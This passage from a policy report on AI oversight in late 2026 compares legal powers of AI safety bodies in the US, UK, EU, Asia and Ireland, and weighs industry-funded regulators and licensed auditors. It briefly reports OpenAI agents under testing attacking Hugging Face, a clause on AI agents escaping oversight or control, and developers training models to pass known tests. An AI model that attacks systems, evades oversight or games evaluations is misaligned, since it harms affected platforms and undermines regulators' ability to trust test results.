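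Critics can also point out that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which Chinese developers could use to train and run models, to approved Chinese customers. It seems inconsistent to value the lead so highly and also sell a rival the hardware to close it. The defence bill may soon make such sales harder, which would protect the lead without loosening any safety rule. The China argument is therefore a good reason to keep reviews short and avoid a broad licensing scheme, but a weak reason to oppose incident reports or a test that takes a few weeks.

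### What changed in 2026

The incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, made the danger easier to explain to voters and members of Congress. Cruz, who opposes a new committee, now hopes that the two parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

Opinion polls also suggest that the public is concerned about AI, although they do not show what kind of law people want. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". An exit poll in November found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Because that question combined two subjects, a voter angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one who feared a biological weapon. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

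In the midterm elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56-44 majority in the Senate. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a House seat. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose bill the White House had opposed, beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Local issues may have decided that race, but his dispute with the White House evidently did not prevent him from winning.

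#### Money on both sides

Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Both figures are early pledges rather than campaign totals, but they suggest that the side opposed to strict rules started with much more money.

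After the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Democratic leaders not to give committee chairs to allies of the big technology companies. They also wanted committee chairs to refuse money from funds such as Leading the Future, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. In December the group Irreplaceable launched a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development.

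Companies also lobby on particular bills. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, says that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his 2025 proposal to give American buyers first call on AI chips. The White House backed that effort, and the proposal failed. A year later, congressional leaders accepted three chip bills. Chip controls appeal to members who want to beat China, but the same concern is an obstacle to domestic safety rules.

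OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). This makes it harder for opponents to claim that binding rules would ruin the industry. But it was a smaller change than it sounds, because OpenAI had already asked Congress in June to adopt the states' rules nationally. A large company can also afford compliance costs that would hurt a new competitor.

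### What could pass in 2027?

A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supports it. If Trump vetoes the bill, they will need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every member votes and every Democrat is in favour, an override will take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

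Investigations do not require those votes. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' promises to examine AI and technology companies once Democrats control the committees. Public hearings are therefore very likely in 2027, and they could produce evidence about the incidents that voluntary reporting has missed.

Forecasts for AI legislation are mostly cautious. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Zoe Lofgren, who is expected to chair the House science committee, told FedScoop that politics might make AI bills harder to pass than bills on quantum computing or fusion (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*). Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits, is more hopeful. She sees "real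 dealmaking potential", citing public interest and pressure from new state laws, though her job gives her a reason to sound optimistic.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices and respect intellectual property, among other things. A deal on those subjects could pass without giving anyone the power to review a frontier model.

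Congress seems more likely to approve a larger budget for CAISI and a duty to report incidents, especially if Democrats attach them to a defence or spending bill that Trump wants to sign. Mandatory review before release would be much harder to pass. A general licensing law, or Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, has almost no chance while Trump can veto it, unless an accident changes many Republicans' minds. Bullock told Transformer in July that "maybe nothing will happen for a while", until something frightening creates sudden interest in a stronger CAISI. Similarly, Congress required automatic train-stopping systems only after a deadly rail crash.

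## What powers have other governments given their AI bodies?

Several other governments have moved faster than Congress. The European Commission can now fine a frontier developer and make it withdraw a model, South Korea's science ministry can order a developer to correct a fault, and China's internet regulator can block a chatbot's release to the public. Britain's AISI is probably the best-staffed testing institute, but there is still no law requiring developers to let it test anything.

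### Britain's missing bill

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Such rules would have made it harder for a company to refuse a test. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, soon told executives at Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta that an AI bill would concentrate on large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. eWeek reports that the bill would also have made AISI an arm's-length body, which is publicly funded but runs its own daily affairs. That independence would have made it harder for a minister to suppress AISI's findings.

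The bill never appeared. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied in writing that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", and did not mention AISI. In October a member of the House of Lords asked about "binding regulatory functions" for the institute. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, praised AISI's research and said ministers were committed to preparing the country for AI. She repeated that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, but she too did not say whether the institute would get such powers.

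Under regulation at the point of use, a medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals, for example, and a financial regulator deals with AI in banks. This is sensible for harms that depend on the setting, because a medical regulator knows far more about hospitals than a new AI agency would. But it does not cover models before anyone uses them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so there was no point of use for a British regulator to supervise.

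Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, defended the approach in the Commons in May 2026. He also cited new powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to apply rules on illegal content to chatbots. According to Westminster Brief, when the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked him where the AI bill was, he answered that the government had delivered 75% of its AI action plan, which is mainly about growth.

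#### Why ministers waited

The official reason for the delay is that existing regulators can handle most AI regulation. Business interests and American policy probably mattered at least as much. eWeek describes a turn towards business under Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time, and notes that strict rules might deter large technology investors. Like the United States, Britain declined to sign an international declaration on AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, though the government denied that it was following Washington.

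Britain also depends on foreign models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that the country has no general-purpose model developer of its own and warns that regulation could delay access to the best American models. She cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, relative to the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures are less alarming than she suggests. Britain has no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%, and the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher even though it has such a law.

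### What Parliament wants

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade has set out a more detailed plan. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee found ten gaps in British safeguards, including no statutory power to access models, no power to halt unsafe development and weak protection for whistleblowers. Developers told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each company sets its own threshold for "unsafe" and judges its own models against it.

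The committee would have ministers decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI supply technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, enforce the rules. The regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Its powers would apply both during development and after release, and a material change to a model would trigger a new assessment.

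Under this division, companies might keep talking frankly to AISI's researchers, much as manufacturers do with American crash investigators, because a separate regulator would impose the penalties. But the regulator would need its own technical staff to question AISI's evidence, and Britain would then have two public bodies competing for the same few people.

### The cyber bill as a substitute

Without an AI bill, members of the House of Lords tried to give AISI a legal role in a bill on another subject. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules from 2018 that make essential services, such as energy and health, protect their networks. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the amendments that members had proposed by 26 August. Several of them named the institute, for example:

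- Baroness Kidron wanted AISI or the data-protection authority to be able to bring a small digital company under the rules if its service posed a risk out of proportion to its size.
- Lord Tarassenko wanted digital companies that rely on AI to take account of AISI's guidance when they manage security risks.
- Baroness Harding wanted AISI to be able to ask such companies for a progress report after a serious incident.

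None of these modest requests would have let AISI demand a model before its release, though each would have named the institute in an act of Parliament. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on AISI's powers in response to the Hugging Face attack. It also reports that the government was rejecting Lord Birt's proposal for a single cyber security regulator.

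*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were meanwhile exploring stronger powers, which would restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks. On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. His own policy falls short by that comparison, because AISI has over a hundred technical experts but no law to enforce.

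Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a similar complaint about the measures he announced that day. She told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the plans gave regulators nothing new to enforce, set no dates and placed "no obligation on AI developers".

A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed a new clause on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow. Smith reads the clause much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests, and penalise those that refuse. If a power company used a model, the model's developer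 could count as one of its "critical suppliers" and so come under the law.

Miller argues in *Cyber security* that the clause does too little, though he runs a company that sells AI monitoring and so has an interest in stricter rules. He writes that the clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but leaves reporting of near misses voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

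Both readings may be right, because the clause leaves so much to later regulations. The power is broad and the minister cannot give an example of its use, so it could become a strict inspection regime or do almost nothing. These accounts also do not say that AISI would hold the power.

#### The position in late 2026

In November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He also wants other governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. His office says he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce a frontier AI bill, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the cyber bill as "upcoming". AISI therefore remains a unit of the Cabinet Office with no statutory powers.

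Events in 2026 also showed that a developer's consent may not be enough to let a government body test its models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked non-US testing bodies from accessing frontier models. By October AISI had resumed its work, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British statute could compel an unwilling company to allow testing, but it could not override an American export ban. If Britain required a test that the United States prohibited, the developer would have to break one country's law or stop selling the model in Britain.

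### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission's technology department, can compel developers to cooperate, but the power legally belongs to the Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act gives the Commission sole authority over providers of general-purpose models and requires it to do the work through the office.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

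A case can begin with the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The panel cannot order anything itself, and the Commission may decide to do nothing. If the Commission takes up the case, it has four main powers:

1. It can require documents and information from the provider.
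2. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can demand access through the provider's ordinary interface or by other means, including access to source code.
3. It can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk that the evaluation has confirmed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
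4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can be fined for refusing access as well as for breaking the safety rules. One with turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million.

The EU scheme treats new releases differently from the American bills. Larkfield, the invented company whose testers find a dangerous hacking ability ten days before launch, would not need the Commission's permission to launch. It would have to assess and reduce the risk first, and could be fined if it did not. The Commission's strongest powers are designed mainly for models already on the market. Before ordering a restriction, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can shorten or skip this period in an emergency. The Act also excludes much research and testing before release,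 so it may have little effect on a model that a company uses only to build its next one.

Some companies have promised to do more than the text of the Act requires. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025, under which developers send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks around the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

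The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a recall in the first four months of its new powers, but that is too short a time to call them a failure. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. A dangerous model could do great damage in two years, so the main test will be whether the Commission can use its power to restrict a model within days.

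#### The Meroni doctrine

A 1958 court ruling would make it hard for the EU to give these powers to an independent AI agency. The High Authority, the executive of the EU's forerunner, had let two steel industry bodies run a scheme to even out the price of imported scrap iron. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the payments it owed under the scheme. The court ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks, under its own supervision, but not broad discretion to make economic policy. The treaties had given that discretion to the High Authority, and companies were entitled to have it make the decisions.

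The Meroni doctrine still applies to EU agencies, though the courts have relaxed it. In 2012 Britain challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. Britain lost in 2014 because the law specified when the agency could act and required it to review each ban regularly. An AI agency could probably have a similar emergency power if the law described the danger precisely. A power to decide whether any "systemic risk" is acceptable would be much harder to defend, since that judgement involves weighing safety against innovation and trade.

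European medicines regulation offers a way around the problem. The European Medicines Agency examines a new drug and gives its opinion. The Commission makes the formal decision and nearly always follows that opinion. An AI agency could likewise test models and publish its findings, and the Commission would decide whether to order a recall. If it went against the agency's findings, it would have to explain why in public.

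The department that houses the AI Office currently also promotes European AI and helps fund computing centres for it, so it faces much the same conflict as the US Commerce Department.

### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It gives the main powers to the Ministry of Science and ICT, while the country's AI Safety Institute, housed in a state-funded research institute, does research and testing. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations must identify and reduce risks throughout each model's life and send the ministry the results. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order the company to stop or correct the violation.

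A company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty for a single day's violation could be about 50 times as large. A large foreign developer could easily afford to refuse to comply, though it might still obey to avoid bad publicity or trouble with other Korean regulators.

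Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 created an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the act contains no penalty for those that do not. A developer that refuses to show the government a model therefore faces no more legal risk in Japan than in Britain. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024 inside a government information-technology agency, writes guides to testing and works with similar institutes abroad.

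China's main reviewer is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also an office of the Communist Party. Under rules it issued with six other government bodies in 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice this applies to most public chatbots. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. Officials can ask for details of the training data and the algorithm, order changes, and suspend a service.

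China's system gives the government more control over a public launch than any of the others, but much of the review concerns speech. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". It calls for developers to prepare at least 2,000 questions to test the content of a model's answers, and at least 500 others that the model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the second set. A model could do well on these tests and still be good at finding flaws in power-grid software.

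The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore use an unreviewed model internally, a gap that also weakens most pre-release schemes elsewhere. An association of research institutions represents China in international discussions of AI safety, but it has no power over developers.

### Ireland's host question

In 2026, Ireland debated where to place its AI office. EU countries must enforce much of the AI Act themselves, and the Irish government planned a central office within the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment to coordinate 15 sector regulators. On 9 June, the Irish parliament's committee on AI recommended an independent state agency instead, with its own budget and technical experts, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms*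 (2026).

Having one department both promote and police an industry is a particular concern in Ireland, because many American technology companies run their European business from there. The case against an independent agency was mostly practical. The office had to open by 1 August, less than eight weeks after the committee reported, and a ministry can set up a unit much faster than a legislature can create an agency. The government could have opened the office inside the department and set a date in the law for its independence.

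Ireland's experience with data protection suggests that independence from ministers is not enough to stop a regulator from being more cautious than its foreign counterparts. Its Data Protection Commission is independent, and in 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. But the commission had not wanted to impose a fine, and did so only after the board of European data regulators overruled it.

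The AI Act leaves general-purpose models to the European Commission, so the Irish office will not decide whether a frontier model is safe. The office will have a larger role when a bank or an employer uses AI in a way the Act restricts.

### Do stronger bodies have more capacity?

The table compares these bodies as they stood in late 2026. The staff figures are approximate, and some date from 2025.

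| Body | Host | Legal basis | Access to models | Sanctions | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office | Executive decision | By consent | None | Over 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | AI Act (2024) | Can compel, including source code | Restriction or recall; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | About 125 for all its work |
| South Korea | Science ministry, helped by a safety institute | AI Basic Act | Compulsory reports; inspection after a suspected breach | Corrective orders; fines up to about $20,000 | A few dozen at the institute |
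| Japan | Cabinet headquarters, plus an institute in a technology agency | AI Promotion Act for the headquarters | By consent | None | A few dozen at the institute |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Rules of 2023 and older cyber laws | Assessment and filing before public launch | Can block or suspend a service | No separate figure for AI |
| Ireland | Enterprise department, or an agency if the committee prevails | EU AI Act and Irish law | Mostly through sector regulators | Fines under the EU act, but none on general-purpose models | Not settled |

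The bodies with the most power do not have the most testers. AISI cannot compel anyone, but it has found faults that developers then fixed. The EU office has about as many staff, but they also write guidance, support European companies and coordinate 27 national governments, so only some of them can examine a frontier model. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with safety testing, roughly a tenth of what AISI spends in a year. South Korea's and Japan's institutes are similar in size, though only South Korea can punish a developer.

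Six cases are too few to show whether legal power makes it easier or harder to build a good team. A new regulator might attract money because its decisions matter, or lose researchers who would rather study models than write legal notices. The British committee's plan would avoid that trade-off by leaving the researchers in AISI.

Giving an AI body legal power also takes much longer than staffing it. Britain had people testing models within months of starting its taskforce. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. If Britain or the United States waits for a serious accident before drafting a law, it may need years to give anyone the power to prevent another, even though it will already have staff who can explain what went wrong.

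## Could an industry-funded body or private auditors do the review?

The EU has strong legal powers over AI developers but too few testers. The developers have the money and employ most of the people who can test a frontier model, so several proposals would make them pay for the review. Six companies paying $14 million a year each could cover the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI, and a private body could pay its staff more than federal limits allow.

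The companies could fund a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Alternatively, the government could license private auditors and require each developer to hire one.

### How FINRA works

Most American plans for AI self-regulation copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that took its present form in 2007 under a 1938 law.

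Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot resign without leaving the business. More than 3,000 firms belong, and their fees pay for most of FINRA's work. The board includes industry representatives, but it must have more public governors, who are supposed to have no material ties to the industry.

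The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA can write its own rules, but the SEC has to approve them, as the law professor Andrew Tuch stresses in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA*. The SEC can also change the rules itself. If FINRA accuses a firm of misconduct, one of its panels hears the case and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

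An AI version would have far fewer members. If six developers paid equal shares and one left, the body would lose a sixth of its budget. Compulsory membership would prevent that, but only Congress could impose it.

### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chairman, published a plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. According to Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, it would work as follows:

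1. The United States would set up the body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and most of its money would come from industry.
2. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public.
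3. Developers would voluntarily share such models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.
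5. After release, developers would work with the body to fix critical weaknesses. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among them.

Unlike the computing thresholds in most American bills, a definition of frontier models based on ability would cover a dangerous model that took little computing to train. The body would also update its tests, perhaps every three months at first.

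The timing is less clear. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model the day before release would apparently comply. Fortune (2026) describes the period as "at least 30 days", which would be much stricter. Hassabis also doesn't say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. A board that depended on developers' money would have a reason to delay that decision.

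Developers would help write the first tests, so they would know roughly what to train their models for. Hassabis accepts this is a weakness, and wants the body to build enough expertise to write its own secret tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The body Hassabis proposes could start sooner because its first stage needs only the developers' consent. He told Axios he hoped to have it running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

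### From the Treasury's plan to an industry plan

Within days, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of that report, describes the plan as an attempt to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies that disliked the improvised decisions of June. Both industries would help set the safety standards. Officials had not decided who would pay, what the tests would cover or what the SEC would do.

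The SEC would be an odd supervisor. It knows how to oversee a body like FINRA, but its expertise is in securities, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still privately held in July.

Neither plan had produced a working regulator by early December. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of an article in The Information based on unnamed sources.

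OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that the companies planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes FINRA as SAFA's model, but without a supervising agency, SAFA would lack the part of that model that protects the public from the body's members.

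SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners had not agreed on whether it should also test models itself, which might duplicate CAISI's work. They expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations. That would leave a large gap, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

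Competition law is another obstacle. Le360 reports that even a purely private body would need a law to protect its members from accusations of running a cartel. Companies can usually share safety research without much risk, but an agreement among the three leading developers to delay their products would look much more like a cartel. Amodei has asked the government to grant a narrow waiver for some safety discussions.

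In September, Bessent told a House committee that the laboratories wanted a "liability exemption" and should not get one, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Congress could easily allow competitors to discuss safety without protecting them from lawsuits by victims. But Bessent's wider worry, that large laboratories would use regulation to shut out competitors, applies to SAFA too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly objected that a small group of companies should not set the rules for everyone.

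### Licensed auditors

An auditor normally checks one company at a time and writes no rules. In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license competing private regulators and let AI companies choose among them. The June draft of the Great American AI Act contains a detailed scheme of this kind.

CAISI would license the auditors, called "independent verification organizations". An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding sources and submit its methods for approval. CAISI would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete, or if models the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected.

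Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, each large developer would choose a licensed auditor for its twice-yearly audits. The developer would presumably pay the auditor, though the draft has no clause on payment. The auditor could read unredacted records, question employees and inspect systems. It would then send CAISI a report with any corrective actions it recommended.

As in the later FRONTIER Act, those recommendations would not bind the developer by themselves. The developer would have 30 days after the audit to send CAISI its response, along with the auditor's opinion of that response. It could face daily fines for failing to hire an auditor, refusing access or misleading CAISI in the response, but the draft has no separate fine for rejecting the recommendations. The draft would let CAISI close this gap by writing rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

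The auditor would also have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which is partly a political judgement. Two honest auditors might agree that a model had a small chance of helping a terrorist, yet disagree about whether its value to medicine justified the risk. A developer free to choose between them would prefer the more tolerant one.

After a catastrophe, victims could sue the auditor only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would audit a product that might cause billions of dollars in damage if they could be held liable. But with immunity this broad, a merely careless auditor would risk little except losing its licence.

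#### State laws and the White House Accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. A company can release and replace several models in a year, so a yearly audit is better suited to checking its safety procedures than to judging each model. The developer would presumably choose and pay the auditor, as companies do with their accountants. The auditor's advice would mainly put problems on record unless the law made it binding.

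California's two measures began as bills in 2025 and took a milder approach. Under an early version of SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems. Applying would have been voluntary, and a certificate would have helped developers defend themselves against injury lawsuits. A developer that ignored the certifier's advice would have risked losing that defence but could still have sold its product. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither text required frontier developers to have an audit.

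Signatories of the White House Accord are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards for internal controls are due, which creates demand for auditors before anyone has agreed on a standard for them. The signatories also agreed to publish, by 31 December, a timetable for technical controls that monitor their models, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The first auditors may therefore spend their early months checking plans rather than safeguards already in use.

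### The credit-rating problem

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to judge how safe those securities were. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies also used poor models of the housing market, so being paid by the banks does not explain every mistake, but it gave them little reason to look for errors when finding them would drive customers away.

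Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest comparison to AI companies funding their own evaluators. FINRA partly addresses the problem by giving public governors a majority on its board. But they warn that public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time, so a board may come to favour the industry even if its formal composition stays the same.

A better answer is to stop companies from choosing who examines them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, auditors for about half of nearly 500 factories were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The results, published in 2013, showed that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution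 standard, and that the factories cut their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, and a smoke reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about a frontier model. Still, the results suggest that industry can pay for honest audits if it does not control who gets the work. Congress could apply this to AI by having CAISI collect the fees and assign the auditors. The Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the system.

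#### Separating standards, tools and tests

Nguyen and colleagues have the fullest reply to the conflict of interest. They would divide the work into three parts with separate finances:

- Neutral organisations would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without any money from AI companies.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks.
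- Institutions with a record of public-interest work would evaluate the models. A research organisation such as RAND could bring experience with secret information, and a group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology could bring expertise in civil rights.

This would let industry pay for expensive equipment without letting it decide what counts as a pass. It would also make results from different evaluators easier to compare. But companies that maintain the testing tools might learn enough about the tests to train their models to pass them, so the evaluators would still need secret tests.

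Neutral funding may also be hard to find. Congress has been slow to fund CAISI, and some of the largest private donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies. The plan is vague about who would pay the evaluators. Its proposal to tie model access to long-term funding would help protect an evaluator that criticizes a company. But the plan separates company money from the standards more strictly than from the testing, so some of that money could still reach the people doing the tests.

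### Secrets, allies and staff

An AI evaluator may learn how to attack a power grid, which is more dangerous knowledge than the evidence of fraud a FINRA examiner might find. A private body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group within the intelligence agencies help evaluators design realistic tests, but not write them. The public would see general ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would see the most dangerous details. They want to set these levels of access before the first alarming result, because officials might otherwise classify almost everything.

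An American body that depended on American companies would also struggle to persuade other governments to trust its certificates. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for work on privacy and other rights. Those seats would help only if the people holding them could see the evidence. A British representative who received a pass mark without the test results would have little reason to trust it over AISI's own work.

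Finding enough evaluators is harder. Private pay may attract some people from AI companies, but it may also draw others away from public testers. SAFA's planners discussed several candidates for scientific adviser, including Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. Both already work on evaluation, though the planners had not necessarily approached either of them. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships that oblige graduates to work as evaluators for a time, and rules that discourage evaluators from moving straight to the companies they test. These measures could enlarge the profession over several years, but not in time for the first reviews.

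The government could do some of the review itself and leave the rest to private bodies. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but argues that it cannot replace public oversight (Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*). Under Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, as MeriTalk describes it, NIST would write the standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before release. The government could then compare an auditor's conclusions with its own test results.

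### How much power can Congress give a private body?

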